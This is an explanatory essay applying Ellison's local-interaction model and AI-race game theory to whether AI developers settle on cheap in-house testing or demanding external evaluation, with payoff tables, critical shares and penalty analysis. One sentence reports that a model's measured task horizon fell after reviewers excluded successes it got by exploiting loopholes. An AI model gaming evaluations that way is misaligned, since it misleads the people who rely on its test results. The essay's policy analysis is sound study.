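# Which safety-testing norm spreads when AI developers copy their neighbours? Ellison's local-interaction model applied to evaluation practices

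## The question, the game and two meanings of "safe"

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A company preparing a release can run these tests cheaply with its own staff and keep to its schedule. It can also join a slower arrangement in which several developers use the same tests and let outsiders check the results. The slower arrangement costs more and is worth it only if the developers the company deals with have joined too. So each company has a reason to look at what others are doing before deciding, and a way of testing can spread from one company to the next.

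Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to study a large population of players who each gain by doing what the players around them do, and who respond only to a few neighbours. The population moves fairly quickly to the practice that is the better bet for a player unsure what the neighbours will do, even if everyone would do better under another practice. Applied to AI developers, this result seems to predict that cheap testing will spread, but the prediction depends a good deal on how developers make decisions. Ellison's players work out what works best against their neighbours' current choices rather than simply copying them, and a population that copies its most successful members can end up at the opposite outcome.

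### What developers choose between

An evaluation practice covers how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, who checks the tests, and what the developer does with the results. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual in-house process. Staff first measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test whether the safeguards work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can join at either stage. They may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods, try to disprove its safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

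How much outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on the access and time the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into levels. At the lowest level before release, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings and retrain it to see what it is capable of. The time they get also varies widely. Two outside groups, Apollo and the UK government's AI institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, and that the evaluation group METR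 received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

Giving outsiders more access places a greater burden on a developer. Charnock and colleagues list the staff time needed to supervise them, the risk of leaked trade secrets, and interference with the release schedule. In return, the developer gets more reliable results and more trust from governments and customers. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary safeguards from other industries can contain most of the burden. That is plausible for leaks but less so for delay, because safeguards don't remove the extra time that longer tests need.

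Developers benefit from *sharing* a practice because it lets them compare results. Test scores depend heavily on how the tester set up the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. In a hacking exercise run by the UK institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that the model got by exploiting loopholes. Developers who make these choices differently cannot compare their results, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes comparison difficult. A developer that adopts a common protocol alone takes on the expense but has no other developer's results to compare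 with its own.

Developers are making choices of this kind now. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could keep it with a thorough audit or a thin one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to open a safety standards body around the turn of the year, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

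Real testing practices vary in several ways, but the game uses only two. The **light practice**, A, is cheap in-house testing that gives a developer a middling payoff whatever its neighbours do. The **demanding practice**, B, is slow, shared and externally checked testing that gives the best payoff when the neighbours do it too and a poor one when they do not.

### The game

Suppose two developers deal with each other and each picks one practice. The table gives the payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left.

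| Developer's own practice | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A (light) | 80 | 60 |
| B (demanding) | 10 | 90 |

The numbers come from *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000), which used them to pay volunteers in a laboratory experiment. Nobody has measured what testing practices earn AI developers, so the four figures are only illustrative. One possible interpretation is that two light testers both ship on time and earn 80 each, while two demanding testers share the work, trust each other's results and earn 90 each. A demanding tester paired with a light one bears the delay and expense for little benefit, and earns 10. The light tester in that pair earns 60, less than it would with another light tester, perhaps because its partner is used to better results and gives its results little weight.

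This is a **coordination game**, in which each player does best by matching the other. If everyone uses A, a developer that switches to B alone sees its payoff drop from 80 to 10. If everyone uses B, a developer that switches to A alone sees its payoff drop from 90 to 60. Nobody switches in either case, so both outcomes are stable, and stability alone can't predict which one will occur.

Efficiency and risk rank the two outcomes differently. All-B is **payoff-dominant**, or efficient, because it gives every developer 90, while all-A gives 80. But A is **risk-dominant**, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow either practice. At even odds, A earns (80 + 60)/2 = 70 and B earns (10 + 90)/2 = 50. The losses just worked out also favour A. A developer who alone switches away from all-A loses 70 points, while one who alone switches away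 from all-B loses only 30, so a wrong guess about the other player hurts a B-player much more.

With several neighbours, what matters is the share of them using A. Call it *q*, and let a developer's payoff be the average over its neighbours. Then A earns 80*q* + 60(1 − *q*), which is 60 + 20*q*, and B earns 10*q* + 90(1 − *q*), which is 90 − 80*q*. The two are equal when 100*q* = 30. The general formula, which appears in the survey by Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, divides the loss from leaving all-B by the sum of the two losses:

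q* = (90 − 60) / ((80 − 10) + (90 − 60)) = 30/100 = 0.3

This is the **critical share**. Once more than 30% of a developer's neighbours test lightly, the developer's best choice is to test lightly too. In a game with two practices, A is risk-dominant exactly when q* is below one half. The payoffs for a developer with four neighbours are as follows.

| Neighbours using A | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Better choice |
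|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 80 | 10 | A |
| 3 of 4 | 75 | 30 | A |
| 2 of 4 | 70 | 50 | A |
| 1 of 4 | 65 | 70 | B |
| 0 of 4 | 60 | 90 | B |

A demanding tester in this position can put up with one light neighbour out of four. Two are enough to make it give up.

The ranking of A over B depends on the particular payoffs. At even odds, A leads by 20 points, and adding 40 points to either of B's payoffs would close the gap, since each payoff counts for half. If a lone demanding tester earned 55 instead of 10, say because customers paid extra for an outside check whatever the neighbours did, q* would rise to about 0.55. B would then be risk-dominant as well as efficient, and Ellison's result would favour demanding testing. The forecast that light testing wins therefore depends on demanding testing actually being a poor bet for a developer whose neighbours may not join in.

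### Safe for whom?

Economists often call the risk-dominant choice "safe". In this game that choice is A, the light tests. A developer using A never earns less than 60, while a developer using B may earn 10. The word can mislead when the subject is safety testing. If populations of this kind settle on the "safe" practice, they settle on A, but a reader may well mistake this for good news about AI.

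The payoffs count only gains and losses to the developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that light testing misses a dangerous ability in one model out of five and demanding testing does so in one out of twenty. If those rates were instead one in two and one in a thousand, the payoffs in the table would change only if some of the harm reached the developer through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A developer can therefore be right that light testing is safe for its business even though the practice leaves everyone else more exposed. Likewise, "efficient" means best for the developers playing the game, without counting effects on the public.

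The demanding practice is probably also the safer one for the public. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and more time reduce false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability, and that outsiders can't catch anything before release if they have no access until then. But one demanding arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's, which the law professor Lilian Edwards described to Krywko as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who grow fond of the company's staff could run expensive tests and still give the public false reassurance. The link between B and public safety is therefore likely, but it depends on the evaluators staying independent and needs an argument separate from the game. From here on, "risk-dominant" refers to what is safe for the developer, and "safe" without qualification means safe for the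 public.

### Neighbours, mistakes and conventions

Extending the game from two developers to an industry requires a network, a map of who deals with whom. A developer's **interaction neighbourhood** is the set of players whose choices affect its payoff. For an AI company, these might be the firms with which it shares evaluators, test results or customers. Its **information neighbourhood** is the set of players whose practices and payoffs it can see. This may be larger, because a company can see how a rival is doing even if the two share nothing. In Ellison's simplest arrangement, the players stand in a circle and each deals with the *k* nearest on either side. Later work lets each player see the *m* nearest on either side, with *m* at least as large as *k*. Real industries aren't circles, but the shape makes it easy to follow how a practice spreads through overlapping neighbourhoods.

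At each time step, some players get the chance to reconsider their choices. They mostly follow a fixed rule, but in rare cases one makes a **mistake**, which is any choice that departs from the rule. Weidenholzer explains that mistakes can also be deliberate experiments or the choices of newcomers who do not know the history. Anthropic may be an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to taking in embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. If those competitors test lightly, a company following Ellison's rule would not have done this, so the commitment is a mistake in the model's sense, however good the reasons for it.

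Amodei's reasons also show a limit of the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that responsible practices lead other companies to match them, partly because such practices attract the best recruits. That plan requires thinking several moves ahead. The players in these models are myopic, meaning they respond to the present state of play without considering how others will respond to them.

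A **convention** is a state in which every player uses the same practice. The running game has two, all-A and all-B. Without mistakes, a population that reaches either one stays there, and which one it reaches depends on where it started. With mistakes, the population keeps moving between the two, because a run of mistakes can tip it from one into the other, but it does not necessarily spend equal time in each. The **long-run convention** (in the literature, the "stochastically stable" state) is the one in which it spends almost all its time as mistakes become very rare. Roughly, it is the convention that takes few mistakes to enter and many to leave. The definition does not specify how long the population takes to get there, which may matter more than where it ends up for an industry only a few years old.

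### Replying to neighbours and copying them

The last part of the model is the rule players follow when they are not making mistakes. Under **best reply**, the rule Ellison uses, a player looks at its neighbours' current choices and picks the practice with the highest payoff against them. Under **copy-the-best**, a player compares the payoffs of everyone in view, itself included, and adopts the practice of whoever got the highest.

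Best reply is easy to confuse with copying because the best reply in a coordination game is often to match one's neighbours. Suppose a developer has ten neighbours, four using A and six using B. If it copied the majority, it would choose B. Its best reply is A, which earns 68 against 58 for B, because the 40% of neighbours using A is already above the critical share. Best reply also doesn't take into account how well any of the neighbours is doing.

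Copy-the-best can lead the same developer to the opposite choice. Suppose it is in the circle with *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, so that it deals with one company on each side and can see two. One of its neighbours tests lightly and the other demandingly. Under best reply it chooses A, which earns 70 against 50 for B. Now suppose that the next two companies beyond the demanding neighbour also test demandingly. The nearer of these is in view and earns 90, because both its neighbours are demanding, while no light tester can earn more than 80. A developer that copies the best will therefore choose B. It may regret this, because the company it copied had two demanding neighbours and it has only one. Neighbours matter less for A, which earns between 60 and 80 whatever they do, than for B, whose payoff depends almost wholly on them.

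The two rules also require different knowledge. A best-replier must see what its neighbours do and know what each practice would earn against them, including the one it has never tried. A copier does not need to understand the game. Weidenholzer defends imitation on those grounds, arguing that people often don't know the payoffs, or find them hard to work out, but know roughly how well their neighbours are doing. The second assumption is the weaker one for AI developers, because companies publish a good deal about how they test their models but very little about what the testing earned or cost them. A developer that wanted to copy its most successful neighbour would often have to guess which one that was.

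## Is the choice of testing practice a coordination game?

Ellison's result predicts which of two conventions a population will reach when it could settle on either. If light testing were better for a developer whatever its neighbours did, only universal light testing would be stable, and every best-replying developer would adopt it regardless of who dealt with whom. The prediction about how practices spread is therefore of interest only if demanding testing could remain stable once every developer had adopted it.

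Whether the running game is a coordination game depends on the 60 that a light tester earns among demanding neighbours. Those neighbours earn 90, so nobody wants to leave all-B. Suppose the light tester earned 95 instead, because it ships first and takes customers from the others. Then A would earn more than B against both a light neighbour (80 versus 10) and a demanding one (95 versus 90), although everyone would still prefer all-B, at 90 each, to all-A, at 80 each. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**, in which self-interest leads the players to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

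*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a **Stag Hunt**. The name comes from hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The running game is a Stag Hunt, but testing has features of both games because developers decide whether to adopt the practice during a race.

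### One round of a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) began a family of formal models of AI races. Two developers compete over a series of rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, following safety procedures at a cost *c*, or UNSAFE, skipping them at no cost and developing faster by a factor *s*. The developers share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version of the payoffs.

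| Developer's own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −c + b/2 | −c + b/(s + 1) |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Subtracting the upper row from the lower one gives the same answer in both columns:

gain from UNSAFE = c + b(s − 1) / (2(s + 1))

This is positive whenever *s* exceeds 1, so in a single round UNSAFE always has the higher payoff. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, SAFE earns 1 and UNSAFE earns 2.4 against a SAFE rival, while SAFE earns 0.6 and UNSAFE earns 2 against an UNSAFE rival. The gain from choosing UNSAFE is 1.4 whatever the rival does, so a single round involves no coordination.

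*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) identifies the payoffs in its AI race as those of a game called Deadlock, which is neither a coordination game nor a prisoner's dilemma. Two UNSAFE developers earn 2 each and two SAFE ones earn only 1 each, so self-interest leads both developers to the outcome they prefer. If testing were like this, developers would have no reason to want a joint move to demanding practices, and any pressure for one would have to come from outside.

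### The prize and the disaster

The full model adds a reason for speed and a reason for caution. Whoever first completes *W* steps of development wins a large prize, which this account writes as *V* because B already stands for a practice. Two developers who finish together split it. An UNSAFE developer needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so it always beats a SAFE one. But with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Averaged over the rounds, the payoffs become:

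- SAFE against SAFE: V/(2W) + b/2 − c
- SAFE against UNSAFE: b/(s + 1) − c
- UNSAFE against SAFE: (1 − r)(sV/W + sb/(s + 1))
- UNSAFE against UNSAFE: (1 − r)(sV/(2W) + b/2)

Han and colleagues distinguish short races from long ones. In a short race, the prize is far larger than anything a developer earns along the way, and only *s* and *r* matter. Two SAFE developers then do better than two UNSAFE ones when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But players in the model imitate those who earn more, with occasional random changes, and this process favours SAFE only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the point at which SAFE becomes risk-dominant. For *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. When *r* is below 0.33, in what they call the innovation zone, UNSAFE gives the better joint outcome and also spreads. When *r* is above 0.78, in the compliance zone, SAFE gives the better joint outcome and spreads.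 Between the two boundaries, in the dilemma zone, developers would jointly earn more from SAFE, but UNSAFE spreads.

The dilemma zone contains two different games. A lone UNSAFE developer among SAFE rivals wins the whole prize instead of half, and *s* times sooner, so it gains by deviating unless 2*s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1. All-SAFE is therefore stable only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 0.67 for *s* = 1.5. All-UNSAFE is stable at nearly any risk, because a lone SAFE developer never wins. The next table shows the results for *V* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, values that Han and colleagues often use, with *b*, *c* and *s* as before. SAFE always earns 51 against SAFE and 0.6 against UNSAFE.

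| Disaster risk r | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock |
| 0.5 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Coordination; UNSAFE is risk-dominant |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Coordination; SAFE is risk-dominant |

The row for 0.7 has the same structure as the running game. SAFE is efficient, UNSAFE is risk-dominant, and the critical share of UNSAFE neighbours is about 0.19. So a race can be a coordination game of the kind Ellison studied, but only if carelessness ruins the careless developer about 70% of the time. It is hard to believe that skipping an outside check on a model is nearly that risky for the company.

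A smaller speed advantage hardly helps. If light testing made a developer only 10% faster, all-SAFE would still be stable only at a disaster risk above 0.55, because in this model the slightest lead wins the whole prize. More competitors make all-SAFE harder to sustain. With five racers and *s* = 1.5, Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone extends to 0.94, since a larger group is more likely to contain a developer that cuts corners and wins. By the same reasoning as before, all-SAFE is then stable only above 0.87.

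In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter, so each round's earnings determine which conventions are stable. With the same *b*, *c* and *s*, both conventions are stable for disaster risks between 58% and 70%. Those figures assume that caution costs half of a developer's share of the market, which is far too much for testing. With a cost of 0.05 instead of 1 and a speed advantage of 10%, all-SAFE is stable above a risk of only 6.9%, but all-UNSAFE is stable only below 7.3%, so the range where both are stable almost disappears. If testing is a coordination game, speed and private risk are probably not the reason.

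### Detection, shared harm and conditional play

In the original model, an UNSAFE developer that gets caught earns nothing in that round, and a SAFE rival takes the whole market. This has little effect in a short race, where the prize makes up nearly all of the payoff. It has a large effect in a long race, but it doesn't produce two stable conventions. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no disaster risk, all-UNSAFE stops being stable once the chance of detection passes 0.43, and all-SAFE becomes stable only above 0.58. Between those values, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, as in the game of Chicken.

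A careful developer profits from having a careless rival, because it gets the rival's customers when the rival is exposed. The model leaves out a similar effect in disasters. When an UNSAFE winner suffers a disaster, the prize vanishes, though in a real market the runner-up might well collect it. If it did, then for *s* = 1.5 no level of risk would make both conventions stable in a short race. For testing to be a coordination game, demanding testing must instead be *less* rewarding among light testers than among demanding ones.

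Han and colleagues also report that the dilemma can reverse in a long race. With a 60% chance of detection, SAFE has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, even if disasters never happen, yet two UNSAFE developers would have a higher combined payoff than two SAFE ones whenever the disaster risk is below about 0.22. They conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But their measure of social welfare is the average payoff of the racers and excludes everyone else, so it gives no grounds for encouraging light tests of a model that could harm the public.

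If a disaster also costs the careful rival its earnings, the model's results change very little in a short race, because a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one has almost nothing to lose. In a long race, unsafe play increases slightly, because being careful no longer protects a developer from the other's accident.

Players may also respond to each other during the race. A conditionally safe player starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's previous move. This doesn't change the boundaries in a short race, but in a long race without detection it lowers the disaster risk at which careful play prevails from 0.64 to 0.25, because an UNSAFE player can no longer exploit a patient rival round after round.

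Fernández Domingos and Han show that whether both conventions are stable can depend on whether players can change their behaviour during the race. Their race, which they designed for an online experiment, lasts nine rounds on average. If players must stick to SAFE or UNSAFE throughout, both conventions are stable for maximum disaster risks between about 0.52 and 0.92. If players can react to each other, one who plays UNSAFE once and then copies its rival finishes half a step ahead of an always-SAFE player and takes the prize at almost no risk. Always playing SAFE is therefore no longer stable at any of the three risk levels they study. At risks of 0.1 and 0.6 only strategies that begin with UNSAFE survive, and at 0.9 only the conditionally safe strategy does. A developer could do something similar by skipping the outside check for one important release and resuming it afterwards. Two stable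 conventions are therefore more likely where a practice is hard to drop for a single release, for instance because long contracts bind the developer to its evaluators.

### Races on networks

In the models so far, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the race on networks. Each player sticks to SAFE or UNSAFE, runs a separate race against every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Then a randomly chosen player picks one neighbour at random and copies its strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's lead in total payoff.

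On a square lattice, the results are nearly the same as in a population where everyone meets everyone, whether each player has four neighbours or eight. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, markedly reduce unsafe play in short races, though they don't remove the dilemma zone. The reduction is larger when a player's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other. In long races, scale-free networks encourage risk-taking, occasionally even where the racers would jointly do better with SAFE.

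Hubs tend to play SAFE in short races, and Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the effect of making the best-connected players do so permanently. Unsafe play fell sharply as they converted the hubs, then more slowly as they converted players with fewer links. In long races, committing only the largest hub (0.1% of the population) to SAFE led everyone to play SAFE in most runs.

Regulators may need to win over more than the two or three best-connected AI companies, because the gain from uneven networks disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of neighbours. The gain arises because a hub collects a separate prize from every race it wins, so it looks very successful to players who might copy it. A company selling in many unrelated markets may resemble such a hub, but several companies racing to build the same kind of model do not. The running game averages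 payoffs over neighbours, so it corresponds to the version without the gain.

The lattice results don't test Ellison's prediction either, because the players imitate their neighbours instead of choosing best replies as his do. One of the cases Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate, with a disaster risk of 0.5 and *s* = 1.5, is a prisoner's dilemma. A player choosing best replies would play UNSAFE there on any network, whatever its neighbours did, so any safe play that survives is due to imitation.

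### The case for two conventions

These race models leave out a large part of why developers might want to match each other's tests. In them a careful developer gets nothing from a careful neighbour except a slower competitor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, take a broader view of what companies gain and lose. They list five conditions that make it easier for competitors to develop AI responsibly:

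- each company trusts the others to do the same;
- all gain a lot if everyone does;
- a company that does so alone loses little;
- a company that exploits the others' restraint gains little;
- all lose a lot if nobody shows restraint.

The last four concern the payoffs, which are 90, 10, 60 and 80 in the running game. With these payoffs, adopting demanding tests is worthwhile only for a developer that expects more than 70% of its neighbours to do the same.

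Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as having a single equilibrium, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. But they define a collective action problem loosely. Cutting corners only has to be each company's best choice given what it *expects* the others to do, not its best choice whatever they do. Developers stuck at all-A in the running game fit that definition too. Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings can bring a prisoner's dilemma closer to a Stag Hunt, because a company that cuts corners today may face retaliation tomorrow. They consider the Stag Hunt easier to solve.

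One reason to expect two conventions is that a serious accident might hurt every developer, through new laws or a collapse in demand. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is above a slowly rising safety threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader stops some distance above the threshold and waits. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable. A firm that holds back alone gives up profit but remains in danger because its rival keeps racing, while two firms that hold back together can remove the danger.

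This is good support for the idea that shared losses can create two conventions, with two qualifications. Unlike Ellison's players, the firms in this model look far ahead, so the result carries over only if the running game's payoffs represent the long-run value of each practice. Pacing also becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Testing that neighbours cannot observe would presumably be harder to sustain for the same reason.

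Shared accidents make testing a coordination game only when developers believe that the danger is considerable or that many of their neighbours test lightly. Suppose two developers stand to earn 100 each, each light tester has a 20% chance of causing an accident that wipes out both developers' earnings, and demanding tests remove that chance at a fixed cost. If the neighbour tests demandingly, switching from light to demanding tests raises a developer's expected earnings, before the cost of testing, from 80 to 100, a gain of 20. If the neighbour tests lightly, the switch raises them from 64 to 80, a gain of 16, because the neighbour may still cause an accident. Both conventions are therefore stable if the cost is between 16 and 20. With five neighbours instead of one, the range widens to between 6.6 and 20. With one neighbour and a 2% chance of an accident, it narrows to between 1.96 and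 2.

Common test methods are a more dependable reason to coordinate, because they bring benefits even if no accident ever happens. A shared protocol makes results comparable and lets companies split the cost of building the tests and training the evaluators, which a company adopting it alone would bear in full. *GT-HarmBench* classifies standard-setting as a coordination game. But nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the delay, and developers could coordinate on a light protocol just as easily.

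Buyers and regulators may also give developers a reason to match their neighbours. Askell and colleagues observe that customers can rarely judge the safety of an AI system. Customers may therefore take the industry's usual practice as a guide. If nearly every developer offers an outside check, the one without it looks suspicious and loses business. But customers may not think to ask for a check when no other developer offers one, and a developer that pays for it gets little credit. This would explain why a light tester in the running game earns less among demanding neighbours than among light ones.

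### The case against

First-mover gains work in the other direction. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to market can make it costly for customers to switch and can secure scarce data, hardware and staff. A developer that tests lightly while its neighbours test demandingly would receive these gains. Its payoff in the running example is 60, and all-B is stable only if that stays below the 90 it would get by matching its neighbours. A head start worth more than 30 points would therefore turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

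They do not take such gains for granted. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, know the market better and face clearer regulation, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. It presents the case for racing as a belief that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest once one counts the added risks and the likelihood of provoking others to race. If that is right, some developers may be acting as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they are not. A developer's best reply depends on what it believes its payoffs are, so this mistake would have the same effect as a real prisoner's dilemma.

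The more damaging objection is that much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither make nor buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software for assessing criminal defendants, which harms the defendants rather than the courts that buy it. A large enough disaster could also exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Harm that developers don't bear doesn't enter their payoffs, so the argument from shared losses fails where it relies on such harm. Developers might then earn more at all-A than at all-B, as in Deadlock. In that case they would have no common interest in agreeing to test better, however much the public needed it.

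Both conventions seem most likely to be stable for ordinary commercial releases, where a few weeks' lead helps a company but doesn't win it the whole market, and where large customers compare suppliers. The prisoner's dilemma better describes a race towards a system that would let its owner shut out everyone else. Askell and colleagues expect customers and courts to have little influence there, since the value of such a lead would hardly depend on either. The same company could be in both situations at once, with one model on sale and another in development.

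### What a penalty changes

An outside penalty can alter the game whichever of these descriptions is right. Suppose every developer that tests lightly pays a penalty *f*, whatever its neighbours do. In the running game A then earns 80 − *f* against a light neighbour and 60 − *f* against a demanding one, while B still earns 10 or 90. Leaving all-B alone now costs a developer 90 − (60 − *f*), or 30 + *f*. Leaving all-A alone costs (80 − *f*) − 10, or 70 − *f*. The two losses still add up to 100, so the critical share is

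q* = (30 + f) / 100

| Penalty f | Critical share q* | Light neighbours out of four that a demanding tester can put up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 80 | above 1 | 4 |

When *f* passes 20, q* rises above one half and B becomes risk-dominant. When it passes 70, A is no longer stable, and even a developer surrounded by light testers does better with B. If Ellison's result holds, a regulator doesn't need a penalty of 70, because any penalty above 20 lets B spread from neighbour to neighbour and changes which convention the population ends up in. Since *f* is an expected cost, a regulator that catches only half of the light testers would need a fine above 40. A reward of *f* paid to every demanding tester shifts q* by the same amount, because only the difference in payoff between the practices matters.

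Penalties have a weaker effect when they depend on how the neighbours test. Suppose customers punish a light tester only when its neighbours test demandingly, so that A earns 60 − *f* beside B but still 80 beside A. Then q* is (30 + *f*)/(100 + *f*), which is above one half only when *f* is above 40, and no penalty of this kind makes all-A unstable. Such penalties can protect a demanding convention that already exists, but they give a developer surrounded by light testers no reason to switch first.

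A penalty can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, where a lone light tester earns 95, an unconditional penalty above 5 makes all-B stable, and one above 37.5 makes B risk-dominant.

Developers could impose such costs on each other. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues add players who always play SAFE and slow down any rival that has just played UNSAFE, for example by refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher to some extent. If the punishment is severe enough to bring both to a standstill, SAFE becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone. Where the disaster risk is low, though, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses fast development that would have benefited all the racers. Rewards that speed up careful players avoid this problem,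 but in the dilemma zone they generally reduce unsafe play less than punishment does, except when they are both large and very efficient. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, suggests limiting over-regulation by letting companies choose whether to commit to safety and penalising only those that break that commitment. For testing, the weakness is that a company that never commits faces no penalty, so its incentives don't change.

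The possible games have different implications for developers who choose best replies.

| Game | How the payoffs compare | Stable conventions | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | A always pays more, and all-A pays developers more than all-B | All-A | Developers have no common interest in B; change has to come from outside |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A always pays more, but all-B pays developers more than all-A | All-A | A spreads on any network unless penalties or repeated dealings change the game |
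| Coordination, q* below one half | Each practice pays best when enough neighbours use it; A is risk-dominant | All-A and all-B | Ellison's result favours A |
| Coordination, q* above one half | Each practice pays best when enough neighbours use it; B is risk-dominant | All-A and all-B | Ellison's result favours B |
| Chicken | Each practice pays best when neighbours use the other | Neither | Light and demanding testers exist side by side |
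| B dominant | B always pays more | All-B | B spreads on any network |

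## If developers reply to their neighbours: Ellison's result

The long-run convention in the running example depends on how many mistakes it takes to move the population from all-B to all-A and how many it takes to move it back. Kandori, Mailath and Rob counted these mistakes in 1993 for a population in which everyone interacts with everyone else, and Ellison built on their model.

### Everyone deals with everyone

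Take 21 developers, each dealing with the other 20. With a critical share of 0.3, a demanding tester becomes willing to switch when six of its 20 partners test lightly, since both practices then pay it 66. If it happens to switch, the remaining demanding testers each face seven light ones, A pays them more than B, and they follow. So six mistakes in the same period can carry the whole population from all-B to all-A. A light tester is willing to switch only when no more than six of its 20 partners still test lightly, so the way back takes fourteen mistakes. Weidenholzer gives the general formulas for *N* players:

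- from all-B to all-A: (N − 1)q* mistakes, here 20 × 0.3 = 6
- from all-A to all-B: (N − 1)(1 − q*) mistakes, here 20 × 0.7 = 14

If every player errs with a small probability ε, six particular players err together with probability ε^6 and fourteen with probability ε^14. As ε approaches zero, fourteen joint errors become ever rarer relative to six, and the population spends almost all its time at all-A. The higher payoff at all-B matters only to the extent that it raises q*.

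Players in the original 1993 model switch to whichever practice has earned more on average, rather than choosing best replies. Weidenholzer describes this rule as a kind of imitation. The difference between the two rules can matter a great deal when players have different neighbours, but it matters little when everyone deals with everyone, because light and demanding testers then face almost the same mix of partners.

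The prediction can take too long to come true to matter in practice. Kandori and colleagues gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. It has so many users that enough of them to displace it will hardly ever switch independently at the same time. In such a large population, the convention people happen to start with can last indefinitely, even if the theory predicts that another will prevail in the long run.

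### Players in a circle

Suppose the 21 developers are now arranged in a circle, and each deals only with the company on either side (*k* = 1). All of them use B until one switches to light testing (A) by mistake. Each of its neighbours then has one light neighbour and one demanding one, so it would earn 50 by staying with B and 70 by switching to A. It switches at the next opportunity, and the next company along is then in the same position.

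| Stage | Seven developers in a row |
|---|---|
| One developer makes a mistake | B B B A B B B |
| Its neighbours reply | B B A A A B B |
| Their neighbours reply | B A A A A A B |

A then spreads round the circle with no further mistakes. The spread can still fail at the start, because the first light tester has two demanding neighbours, so it earns 60 and would earn 90 by switching back. A spreads only if one of those neighbours reconsiders before the first light tester does, which happens two times out of three if developers reconsider one at a time in random order. Once two adjacent developers use A, neither wants to switch back.

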